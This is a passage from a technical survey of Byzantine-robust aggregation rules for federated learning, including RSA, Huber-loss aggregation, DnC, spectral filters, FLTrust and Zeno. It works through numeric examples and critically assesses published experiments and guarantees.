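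- When attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10,000, RSA and the geometric median again did about equally well and beat the other two.
- When attackers reversed the sign of their messages and made them four times as long, RSA and both medians performed similarly, with the coordinate-wise median slightly behind.

In another attack, every Byzantine client sent a vector whose entries were all 100. Plain averaging withstood this attack too, because adding the same amount to every weight of such a classifier leaves its predictions unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues used this attack to study the effect of $\lambda$ and to compare norms, so these experiments can't reveal much about robustness. Accuracy fell when $\lambda$ was very small or very large, and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties did about equally well.

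RSA stood out on heterogeneous data. Each pair of clients held images of a single digit, and the Byzantine clients all copied one honest client's message, much like the later mimic attack. With four attackers, two digits were missing from the honest data, so the best possible accuracy was about 80%. Krum failed, and RSA did better than both medians. With eight attackers, the limit was about 60%. RSA came close to it, while all the other robust rules failed.

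These tests set $\lambda$ to 0.07 for most of the attacks on identically distributed data, 0.01 for eight sign-flipping clients, and 0.5 for heterogeneous data. The rise to 0.5 is what we would expect from the theory of $\lambda_0$. But a real server doesn't know which attack to expect, so it couldn't choose $\lambda$ in this way. The step sizes of the competing rules were also hand-tuned, so the results are optimistic for all the rules, but the comparison isn't obviously unfair.

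RSA took slightly longer to run than plain averaging, about as long as the coordinate-wise median, and less time than Krum or the geometric median.

### Huber-loss aggregation

The squared penalty uses all the honest information but has no protection, while the unsquared one has protection but behaves like a median. The Huber loss lies between them. For a distance $u$ and a threshold $T$, it is

$$\phi(u) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2}u^2 & \text{if } u \le T, \\ T u - \frac{1}{2}T^2 & \text{if } u > T. \end{cases}$$

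The slope of the Huber loss $\phi$ grows with distance up to a threshold $T$ and is constant beyond it. In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023) have the server return the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_i m_i\, \phi(\|z - x_i\|)$, where $m_i$ is client $i$'s number of training examples. As with the radius in centred clipping, a very large $T$ gives the weighted mean and a $T$ near zero gives the geometric median. They find the point by adapting Weiszfeld's algorithm, which RFA also uses.

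In the five-client example with equal weights, the result moves steadily from one extreme to the other:

| Threshold $T$ | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | (1.09, 0.91) | 0.13 |
| 2 | (1.35, 0.65) | 0.50 |
| 5.7 or more | (2.00, 0.00) | 1.41 |

When $T$ is at least 0.5, all four honest updates lie within the threshold. Client 5's pull on the aggregate is $T$, and the four honest updates together balance it, so the error is $T/4$ until $T$ is large enough for the rule to become the plain mean.

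The output at $T = 0.5$ is also where centred clipping converged. Zhao, Yu and Wan add an analysis of how to choose $T$. If each of $n$ clients has $N$ examples from a common distribution and the noise has tails that decay at least exponentially, $T$ should be of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, the typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one. The error is then of order

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{(1-2\delta)\,N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}\right)\sqrt{d},$$

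ignoring logarithms. For a fixed number of parameters and a small Byzantine fraction $\delta$, this matches the best possible rate, and it avoids the extra bias of the coordinate-wise median. The choice of $T$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the server doesn't have to guess the number of attackers. It does have to know roughly how noisy honest gradients are.

When clients hold different amounts of data, Zhao, Yu and Wan give larger clients a smaller threshold, because an honest client with many examples should be close to the truth. When $\delta$ is small, the error rate is the same as with equal datasets. But client $i$ can exert a pull of up to $m_i T_i$, which still rises with $m_i$ under their formula for $T_i$, so a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it holds.

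Their extension to heterogeneous data covers clients that differ only moderately. Li and colleagues warn in their 2024 survey that the guarantee may fail in extreme cases.

The Huber loss gives a statistical rule when the server uses it to aggregate updates, and a regularisation-based method when it serves as a penalty during training. This raises the question of whether it matters where the function is applied.

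### From penalties to medians

Hold the clients' models fixed and leave out $f_0$. For one parameter, RSA's server then minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_0 - z_i|.$$

The slope of this sum is the number of models below $w_0$ minus the number above it, multiplied by $\lambda$, so it changes sign at the median. Since the $\ell_1$ norm treats parameters separately, the full solution is the coordinate-wise median, which doesn't depend on $\lambda$. With the unsquared $\ell_2$ norm, the server minimises the total distance to the models, so the solution is the geometric median. With the squared $\ell_2$ norm, the solution is the mean.

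So each server step in RSA is a small step towards a median. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the server in the example moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.3), towards the median at (1.0, 1.0). On this view, regularisation is a slow way to apply a statistical rule, and regularisation-based rules do not form a separate class.

The models don't stay fixed, because the penalty also acts on the honest clients. For a single parameter and convex losses, the effect can be worked out exactly. Given $w_0$, an honest client chooses $w_i$ to minimise $L_i(w_i) + \lambda|w_i - w_0|$.

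1. If the slope of its loss at $w_0$ is at most $\lambda$ in size, moving away would cost more in penalty than it saves in loss. The client settles at $w_0$ and pulls on the server with a force equal to that slope.
2. If the slope is steeper, the client moves away until the slope has fallen to $\lambda$. It then pulls with a force of $\lambda$.

Each honest client therefore contributes its gradient at the server's model, clipped to at most $\lambda$, and the server's model settles where these clipped gradients balance. This point is the median of the clients' preferred models only when $\lambda$ is very small.

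The earlier example where the median failed shows the difference. Of 101 honest clients, 51 prefer a parameter value of −1 and 50 prefer +1, so the mean is −0.01. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, which makes $\lambda_0$ about 1.01. The table shows where RSA's server settles without $f_0$, first with the honest clients alone and then with ten added Byzantine clients that always pull upwards.

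| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Honest clients only | With ten Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With $\lambda$ near zero, RSA behaves like the median, and ten attackers can move the result from one end of the range to the other. With $\lambda = 1.1$, it finds the honest mean, and the attackers shift the result by only 0.11. Raising $\lambda$ further only gives the attackers more influence. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend a value somewhat below $\lambda_0$ to keep the error floor low, but here a value slightly above $\lambda_0$ works best.

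This shows that RSA is more than a median, but not that it estimates anything new. The slope of the Huber loss also stops growing at a threshold $T$. If the server aggregated ordinary gradients by minimising a Huber loss with $T = \lambda$, training would settle at the same points as in the table. A trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end would also give 0.10 under this attack. With many parameters, RSA no longer matches Huber aggregation exactly, because changing one parameter of a client's model changes the client's gradient in the others.

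Regularisation-based rules differ from the other classes in how training works. Each client keeps its own model, honest clients adjust theirs in response to the penalty, and the server never computes a centre within a round. The rules limit each client's influence in a similar way to clipping and the Huber loss.

### Later penalty methods

Several later methods build on RSA, and one group of them removes the server. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) describes DRSA, in which each participant exchanges models with its neighbours and an $\ell_1$ penalty applies to the differences between its model and theirs. The sign function then limits each neighbour's influence, just as it limits each client's influence on RSA's server.

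Another branch speeds up training and reduces what clients must send. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) builds on FRPG, an accelerated method in which clients upload the gradient of the penalty instead of their models. This removes a safeguard in RSA, where the server computes the sign itself and so bounds each client's influence whatever the client sends. FRPG's guarantee holds only if Byzantine clients keep their messages within the bound.

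Compression makes the problem worse when a client saves bandwidth by sending only the change in its penalty gradient, which the server adds to a running total. If the server limited only the size of each change, a Byzantine client could send a change of length $\lambda$ in the same direction for 100 rounds and build up a total of $100\lambda$. Dong's server shortens the running total whenever it exceeds the known bound on the penalty gradient's length. This never increases the error for an honest client, because its true penalty gradient lies within the bound.

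Dong uses a Huber function of the distance between two models as the penalty. The penalty is smooth, which suits accelerated methods, but its gradient shrinks as the models get closer, so clients and server no longer agree exactly at the optimum. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this bias shrinks with the Huber threshold. That condition failed in all ten of Dong's test configurations with strongly uneven data. A larger $\lambda$ would have reduced the bias but raised the error floor, so the trade-off in RSA remains.

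Dong's proofs, like RSA's, assume strongly convex losses. They cover models such as logistic regression with a suitable regulariser, or a linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, but not training a whole neural network. Dong cites C-RSA, a compressed variant of RSA that addresses non-convex losses.

### The claim that these methods outperform geometric ones

Without AFA and Zeno++ in the class, this claim by Zhang and colleagues depends on RSA, as does their second claim, that regularisation-based methods have analysis that holds under general conditions.

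The first claim is stronger than the 2018 experiments support. RSA roughly tied with the geometric median on identically distributed data. It was clearly better only on heterogeneous data, under one type of attack, with a linear model on MNIST.

The geometric rules have also changed since then. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Mathematical Optimization in Federated Learning*, agree that statistical rules are vulnerable on heterogeneous data, but report that methods using bucketing converge even with such data and non-convex losses. The statistical rules are therefore ahead on convergence, since RSA's theorem requires strong convexity.

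Dong's more recent results support the claim, with qualifications. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the new penalty methods had the highest accuracy of twelve methods under Min-Max, an attack designed to stay within the spread of the honest updates. Without an attack, a method that combines compression with client momentum was more accurate, and another that takes several local steps per round sent less data in total. The 2024 survey by Li and colleagues still describes this kind of aggregation as at an early stage of research.

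## Decomposition-based rules

Byzantine clients who work together usually push the model the same way, and a decomposition-based rule finds that common direction by factorising the updates.

### The update matrix and its leading direction

The server first centres the update matrix, whose rows are the clients' updates, by subtracting the mean update from every row. Each row then shows how one client differs from the average. In the five-client example the mean is (2.0, 0.0), and the centred matrix is

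$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1.0 & 1.0 \\ -0.8 & 0.8 \\ -1.2 & 1.1 \\ -1.0 & 1.1 \\ 4.0 & -4.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$C = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $v_k$ is a unit vector in parameter space, orthogonal to the others. Entry $i$ of $u_k$ measures how strongly client $i$ follows the direction $v_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the strength of that direction across all clients. The directions are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the updates vary most along $v_1$, the leading direction.

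One way to find $v_1$ is to start from almost any vector, multiply it by $C$ and then by $C^\top$, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Starting from (1, 0), the first pass gives (20.08, −20.06), which rescales to about (0.71, −0.71). Further passes hardly change it. The two singular values are 6.33 and 0.10, so a single pattern accounts for almost all the variation, and most of that pattern comes from client 5.

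### DnC step by step

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, built DnC on this idea, which they borrowed from defences that find poisoned examples in a centralised training set. They wanted a rule that removes malicious updates, because a convergence guarantee means little for a neural network. Under their attacks, training converged to a bad model.

DnC works as follows, with $f$ as the server's upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients:

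1. Choose a random sample of the parameters and keep only those columns of the update matrix.
2. Centre the smaller matrix.
3. Find its leading direction $v_1$.
4. Give client $i$ the outlier score $\langle c_i, v_1 \rangle^2$, where $c_i$ is its centred row. This is its squared distance from the mean along the leading direction.
5. Remove the $cf$ clients with the highest scores, where $c$ is a factor that the server chooses.
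6. Repeat with new samples of parameters, and keep only the clients that survive every pass.
7. Average the full updates of these clients.

The example has only two parameters, so no sampling is needed. With $f = 1$ and $c = 1$, the scores are:

| Client | Centred update | Distance along $v_1$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.0, 1.0) | −1.41 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.8) | −1.13 | 1.3 |
| 3 | (−1.2, 1.1) | −1.63 | 2.6 |
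| 4 | (−1.0, 1.1) | −1.48 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (4.0, −4.0) | 5.66 | 32.0 |

DnC removes client 5 and returns (1.0, 1.0), the honest mean. The honest clients' scores aren't close to zero, because client 5 has shifted the mean away from them. The method still works because a minority that shifts the mean has to lie further from it than the majority does.

### The cost of sampling parameters

Because a server has far fewer clients than parameters, it can compute the scores from the small matrix $CC^\top$, which has one row and one column per client and has $u_1$ as its leading eigenvector. Client $i$'s score is $\sigma_1^2$ times the square of entry $i$ of $u_1$, so the server doesn't need $v_1$. For $n$ clients, the main computation takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of parameters, the same order as Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead estimate that a singular value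 decomposition takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which is infeasible when $d$ is a million, and this is partly why they sample parameters.

This matters because DnC can miss an attack on weights it doesn't sample. In their MNIST experiments, the network had about 406,500 weights, and DnC sampled 10,000 of them in a single pass. If an attacker sends an enormous value for one weight and ordinary values for the rest, there is a 97.5% chance that DnC doesn't sample that weight in a given round. If any malicious client survives the removal, the final average includes the enormous value. This is an extreme case of Zuo and colleagues' objection to DnC's sampling.

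Repeating the procedure helps only slowly, since there would still be about an 8% chance of missing the weight after a hundred passes. Each pass may also remove different honest clients, so with 100 clients and 20 removals per pass, five passes could in principle remove everyone.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against an adaptive attack in which the attackers know the rule and the honest updates but not the random sample. The attackers start at the honest mean and move along a fixed direction as far as DnC will accept. None of the directions used in the paper concentrates the change on a few weights, so the experiments don't test this weakness.

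### The separation lemma

DnC's theory treats honest and malicious updates as draws from two distributions, with means $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$. Let $\epsilon$ be the malicious share, below one half, and suppose that neither distribution has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_B - \mu_M\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon},$$

then the two distributions are "$\epsilon$-spectrally separable". This means that some cut-off exists along the leading direction such that fewer than a share $\epsilon$ of honest updates lie beyond it, and fewer than a share $\epsilon$ of malicious updates lie within it. With 20% malicious clients, the means have to be at least 5.5σ apart.

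Separability, as defined, does not guarantee that DnC removes the malicious updates. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it would permit 15 honest updates to score higher than any malicious one, and removing the top 20 would then remove only five malicious updates. The lemma also concerns the leading direction of the full distributions, which a real server has to estimate from at most a hundred or so updates in a space of 10,000 dimensions.

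For attackers closer than 5.5σ, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give measurements instead of a proof. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DnC filtered out the malicious updates of every attack except the adaptive one, which got through only by staying too close to the honest mean to do much harm. On MNIST, several attacks got through. Most of them moved the mean very little, but LIE ("a little is enough") moved it a lot and still did no damage, which they suspect was because it pushed in an ineffective direction.

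### The results of 2021

In the main tests, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave all clients identically distributed data and made 20% of them malicious. The malicious clients knew all the honest updates. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. The middle column gives the highest such accuracy among seven earlier rules.

| Task | DnC, no attack | Best earlier rule, worst attack | DnC, worst attack |
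|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 30.8% (Multi-Krum) | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 42.9% (Multi-Krum) | 69.2% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 92.0% | 88.3% (AFA) | 90.2% |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 94.0% (AFA) | 94.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is very large, and the adaptive attack hurts DnC most in every row. On MNIST there is almost no gain. The paper reports an increase from 90.7% to 94.3%, but it gets the lower figure by subtracting AFA's accuracy loss from the median's no-attack accuracy. AFA's worst accuracy was 94.0%.

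DnC's advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller when the server sampled 10 of the 50 clients per round. With AlexNet, its worst result was 61.2%, against 50.9% for the trimmed mean. Attackers do less damage in this setting because some rounds include few of them.

Two experimental choices make DnC's results look better. DnC removed exactly as many clients as there were attackers, a number that a real server would have to guess. Each reported accuracy is also the highest that the model reached at any point in training, as it is for the other rules.

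### Spectral filters

DnC is a simplified member of a family of robust mean estimation methods. González and colleagues describe robust mean estimation as the basic version of the aggregation problem, in which each client sends one vector, honest clients have identically distributed data, and the server aggregates once.

The family rests on a connection between variance and error. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine and their average lies at a distance $D$ from the honest average. They move the overall mean by $\delta D$. They also add $\delta(1-\delta)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. So if the variance of all the updates is at most $\lambda$ in every direction, the Byzantine clients can't have moved the mean by more than

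$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta\,\lambda}{1-\delta}}.$$

In the example, the variance along the leading direction is $\sigma_1^2/n = 40.13/5$, or 8.03, and $\delta$ is 0.2. The bound is 1.42, while the actual shift is 1.41.

A spectral filter decides when to stop by computing the largest variance of the updates along any direction. If honest clients could plausibly have produced that variance, the server returns the mean. Otherwise, it removes the updates with the highest scores, or reduces their weights, and computes the variance again. DnC has no such test, so it removes $cf$ clients even when nobody is attacking.

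It is hard to know how much variance honest clients could produce. The ByzFL library includes a "covariance-bound agnostic filter", which, as its name indicates, doesn't need that figure in advance. The library also has smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, which resembles minimum diameter averaging. It averages the group of $n - f$ updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. In the example, this largest variance is 0.03 for the four honest updates and above 9 for any group of four that includes client 5.

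The bound on the shift of the mean doesn't contain the number of parameters $d$, so these methods can avoid the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in the coordinate-wise median's error. Small shifts in a million parameters add up to a large variance along the direction of the combined shift, even if no single parameter looks unusual.

### Honest disagreement in the leading direction

All this assumes that the attack is the main reason why the updates differ. Suppose instead that the honest clients disagree strongly about the first parameter and agree on the second, and client 5 attacks the second:

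| Client | Update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | (5.0, 1.0) | 16 |
| 2 (honest) | (−2.0, 1.0) | 9 |
| 3 (honest) | (2.0, 1.0) | 1 |
| 4 (honest) | (−1.0, 1.0) | 4 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | (1.0, −5.0) | 0 |

The honest mean is again (1.0, 1.0). After centring, the squared entries add up to 30 in the first column and 28.8 in the second, and the two columns are uncorrelated. The leading direction is therefore (1, 0), and all the variation along it comes from honest clients. Client 5 is exactly at the mean in this direction and gets the lowest possible score, so DnC removes client 1 instead.

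| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| DnC | (0.00, −0.50) | 1.80 |
| Plain mean | (1.00, −0.20) | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.67, 1.00) | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |

DnC does worse than no defence here because it drops an honest client, client 1, and keeps the attacker. The median's exact answer is partly luck, since the numbers in this example suit it. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging makes the same mistake as DnC. It drops client 1 because the remaining four updates have a largest variance of 7.2, compared with 7.5 for the four honest ones.

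The attacker's freedom does have a limit. If client 5 had sent (1.0, −6.0), the second column would have dominated and DnC would have removed it. More generally, let $s^2$ be the honest variance in the direction where honest clients disagree most, and $s_a^2$ their variance in the direction of the attack, with the two directions at right angles and uncorrelated. Byzantine clients who all send the same update take over the leading direction only if

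$$D^2 > \frac{s^2 - s_a^2}{\delta}.$$

If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and $s_a$ is near zero, the Byzantine clients can go undetected up to a distance of about $2.2s$. This distance depends on how much honest clients disagree about something unrelated to the attack. A server could check several directions instead of one, but it would then need to remove more clients or decide which directions seem to reflect honest disagreement.

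DnC showed the same weakness in a real network when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. When the attackers knew the honest updates, the Min-Sum attack cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. This attack keeps the malicious update's total squared distance from the honest updates no larger than that of the most distant honest client. The trimmed mean's worst accuracy in the same setting was 57.0%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that honest gradients in such data don't point in a single direction, so DnC can't reliably pick out the malicious ones.

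When the attackers had to estimate the honest updates from their own data, DnC's worst result was 73.9%, ahead of every earlier rule, including the trimmed mean at 61.5%. DnC's advantage therefore depends on how much the attackers know, which is a concern because Byzantine clients, by definition, may know everything.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that mixing the updates before applying DnC mostly worsened the results, although it should reduce the differences between honest clients' updates. They mixed them by resampling, an early form of the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues. Against the less informed attackers, the largest loss of accuracy rose from 12.7 to 79.1 percentage points. They don't explain why, but mixing also spreads malicious content over more of the vectors that DnC screens. They left heterogeneous data as an open problem.

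### Keeping a subspace instead of removing clients

The server can also use the factors to decide which *directions* to keep, and leave every client in. *Flag Aggregator* (2023) starts from a general form for aggregation rules,

$$A(x_1, \dots, x_n) \in \arg\min_{Y \in \mathcal{C}} F(Y),$$

where the updates determine the function $F$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed solutions. With squared distances and no restriction on $Y$, this is the plain mean. A subspace method instead searches for a few directions that fit most of the updates, and drops whatever lies outside them.

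The search can't use the singular vectors of the raw updates, because long updates influence them more than short ones. In the five-client example, the leading direction without centring is (0.85, −0.53), almost exactly the direction of client 5. If the server first rescales every update to length 1, the four honest clients outweigh client 5 and the leading direction becomes (0.75, 0.66). Projecting the plain mean onto that direction gives (1.12, 0.99), an error of only 0.12.

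This simple version isn't safe, though, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. Client 5 could send (−600, −600), which would fit the subspace perfectly and move the mean to about (−119, −119). A subspace rule restricts the directions an attacker can use, so it needs a separate limit on the size of each update.

Singh and Vaswani (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing*, encounter the same sign ambiguity in a different problem. Their clients jointly learn a subspace, so principal component analysis is the task rather than the defence. If the columns of a matrix $U$ span a subspace, the columns of $-U$ span the same one, so a median of such matrices is not meaningful. They instead take the geometric median of the matrices $UU^\top$, which are the same for $U$ and $-U$. The defence is therefore a statistical rule applied to the results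 of a decomposition.

Another way to split a matrix is into a low-rank part, built from a few directions, and a sparse part, with few non-zero entries. Applied to the update matrix, this would separate attacks from honest updates if the honest updates formed the low-rank part and the attacks the sparse one. Singh and Vaswani point out that nearly all work on this split assumes a central computer and corrupted data, not clients that corrupt the algorithm's messages. The split could also miss colluding clients. If ten Byzantine clients all send the same vector, their rows have rank one, so the attack fits in the low-rank part. *FedCut* (2022) uses spectral analysis to detect such colluding clients.

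### Compressing the updates first

Zuo and colleagues' method, PDR (Projected Dimensionality Reduction), compresses each client's update by multiplying it by a random matrix, without factorising anything. The server uses the resulting vectors of $k$ numbers to determine the clients' weights, then applies those weights to the original updates. In the standard setting, seven eighths of the matrix entries are zero, so the multiplication takes little computation. The server can also draw a new matrix each round so that attackers can't prepare for it.

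DnC's sampling can miss a huge change to a single weight, but PDR's compression will reveal it, because with $k = 4096$ each parameter contributes to about 512 of the compressed numbers. With high probability, the compression also roughly preserves the length of every combination of the updates, which should be enough to approximate DnC's singular values. Zuo and colleagues tested PDR with Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and another distance-based rule, but not with DnC.

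PDR speeds up some rules more than others. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, it cut Krum's server time from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds, and the geometric median's from about 1 second to 0.1 seconds. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PDR changed the geometric median's accuracy by less than half a percentage point in nearly all cases where training converged.

Bulyan lost more accuracy, falling from 51.1% to 43.8% when 30% of clients were attackers sending random noise and the data was very uneven. That share of attackers is above Bulyan's limit. Bulyan's second stage also treats each parameter separately, which compression can't preserve, although Zuo and colleagues count Bulyan among the rules PDR covers.

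Their theory is less generous than the experiments. To keep the relative distortion of squared lengths at $\epsilon$ over $T$ rounds, with a failure probability of at most $p$, they require

$$k \ge \frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\left(n + 2\ln\frac{2T}{p}\right).$$

For 50 clients, 100 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, keeping distortion within 10% requires a $k$ of about 126,000. The experiments used 4,096, which guarantees only that distortion stays within about 55% and multiplies the bound on the Byzantine error by 3.5. The small losses in most of the tests suggest that this bound is pessimistic.

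PDR chooses its directions at random, independently of the updates, so Krum with PDR is still a statistical rule. For FLGuard, Lee and colleagues make two smaller copies of each update, one with a random sample of parameters and one that depends on the updates' values, with the 3,072 parameters that vary most between clients. The second copy would include the huge change to one weight that DnC's sample can miss, but on heterogeneous data it also tends to include the parameters on which honest clients disagree.

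### Other meanings of "decomposition"

GAS (gradient splitting) splits every update into blocks of parameters. The server applies an existing robust rule to each block, scores clients by how far their blocks lie from the results, and averages the updates of the clients with the lowest total scores. Each comparison then involves fewer dimensions, which helps distance-based rules detect changes that are too small to stand out in a distance computed over the whole vector. GAS is better seen as a way of running statistical rules than as a decomposition-based rule, because it doesn't factorise a matrix or learn directions from the updates.

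Optimisation papers use "decomposition" to mean splitting a problem among clients. Yang and colleagues, for example, write that heterogeneous data decompose the global gradient into biased local gradients. This describes a problem for aggregation but does not provide a defence against it.

Low-rank compression is the most confusing case, because it factorises matrices and the clients send the factors. *The Panaceas for Improving Low-Rank Decomposition in Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) represents the change to a layer's weight matrix as a product $UV^\top$ of two thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 10, a client sends 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The server averages the $U$ matrices and the $V$ matrices separately.

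Both steps are plain averages, so a Byzantine client can set each of them to any value, just as it can set the mean of ordinary updates. The product of the two averaged factors can then be any matrix of rank 10 or less, with entries as large as the client chooses. The factorisation even helps the attacker a little, since multiplying both averaged factors by 100 multiplies the change to the model by 10,000.

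## Rules that use reference data, past rounds or learned weights

Several well-known rules fall outside the three classes because they use additional information, which may be a small dataset that the server trusts, a record of each client's past behaviour, or weights that the server learns during training. This information can let a server withstand more attackers than a median can, but it can also be wrong.

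### FLTrust

A server with reference data can compute an update of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on about 100 trusted examples in every round, just as a client would. Call the result $x_0$. The server then aggregates the clients' updates in three steps:

1. It gives client $i$ a trust score $s_i = \max(0, \cos(x_i, x_0))$, the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero.
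2. It rescales every update to the length of $x_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$A = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, \frac{\|x_0\|}{\|x_i\|}\, x_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose that in the five-client example the reference update is (1.0, 0.9):

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.00 | (0.95, 0.95) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.99 | (1.12, 0.75) |
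| 3 | (0.8, 1.1) | 0.98 | (0.79, 1.09) |
| 4 | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.99 | (0.90, 1.00) |
| 5 | (6.0, −4.0) | 0.25 | (1.12, −0.75) |

The output is (0.95, 0.85), which is 0.16 from the honest mean. The median and trimmed mean do better here, but they need an honest majority. If clients 3 and 4 also turned Byzantine and sent (6.0, −4.0), the median would return (6.0, −4.0), while FLTrust would return (1.06, 0.42), about 21° from the reference update.

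FLTrust can tolerate a majority of attackers because every update with nonzero weight lies less than 90° from $x_0$ and has the same length as $x_0$. The average therefore also lies less than 90° from $x_0$ and is no longer than it, however many clients are Byzantine. Attackers can still deflect the average within these limits. A client at an angle $\theta$ to $x_0$ has weight $\cos\theta$, and the component of its update perpendicular to $x_0$ is proportional to $\sin\theta$. The client's sideways effect is proportional to the product of the two, which is largest at 45°, where the client keeps 71% of the maximum weight.

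Cao and colleagues removed parts of the rule one at a time, on MNIST digits with unevenly distributed data and 20% malicious clients. The full rule had a test error of 5% to 6% under every attack. Without the cut-off at zero, the error was 28% with no attack and about 90% under most attacks. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies malicious updates by 100 raised the error to 94%. A model trained only on the server's 100 images had an error of 21%.

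On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error was 18% without attackers and at most 20% with them, compared with 16% for plain averaging without attackers. The tests included an adaptive attack that searches for the malicious updates most damaging to FLTrust, though Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They say that on the uneven MNIST data FLTrust can withstand attackers making up as much as 90% of clients, under both existing and adaptive attacks, but a separate test of the adaptive attack supports only "over 40%".

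### When the reference data are wrong

With FLTrust, the server needs representative data instead of having to identify honest clients. If the reference update in the example were (1.0, −0.9), with the wrong sign on the second parameter, client 5 would get 76% of the total weight and the output would be (1.11, −0.39). If client 5 is the hospital with rare patients, it gets a quarter of the usual weight even with a good reference update, unless the server's data include such patients.

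Cao and colleagues measured the effect by drawing a growing share of the reference data from a single class. With ten classes, a share of 10% is representative. The table shows the test error.

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
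| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 60% on CIFAR-10, the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it, so a server operator who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss the weakness.

Their convergence theorem allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the reference data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of reference examples and grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

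The reference data must also be free of poisoned examples. Cao and colleagues think a company can afford to collect 100 clean examples, and mention that Google created such a dataset by having its employees type on its phone keyboard. But employees may not type like the public. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, object that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data could breach privacy.

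### Zeno and Zeno++

FLTrust compares directions, while the earlier rule Zeno tests what each update would do to the model. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update by the estimated fall in loss, minus a penalty for its size:

$$\text{score}_i = L_{\text{ref}}(w) - L_{\text{ref}}(w + x_i) - \rho\,\|x_i\|^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss on a few reference examples and $\rho$ is a small constant. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws the examples after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those examples.

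Suppose the model in the five-client example is at (0, 0) and the reference loss is half the squared distance from (2, 2), so the loss starts at 4. Each honest update lowers it by about 3, while client 5's update raises it to 26. With $b = 1$, Zeno drops client 5's update and returns (1.0, 1.0).

The guarantee needs only one honest client, provided that $b$ is at least $f$. The server then keeps at most $n - f$ updates. The best of them must score at least as well as the best honest update, the second-best at least as well as the second-best honest update, and so on. A Byzantine update can survive only if it appears about as useful as an honest one. The guarantee offers little protection against backdoors, because a backdoored update can also lower the ordinary loss.

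If $b$ is below $f$, the server has to average in some Byzantine updates however badly they score. If $b$ is too high, the bound on the lasting error rises. For identically distributed data, the average squared gradient has a bound that includes the term

$$\frac{2(b - f + 1)(n - f)}{(n - b)^2}\, V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of an honest gradient. With 20 clients, eight of them Byzantine, this is $0.17V$ for $b = 8$ and $1.9V$ for $b = 12$. More training rounds don't shrink the term, so the claim in *Zeno* that the rule converges as fast as training without faults is too strong.

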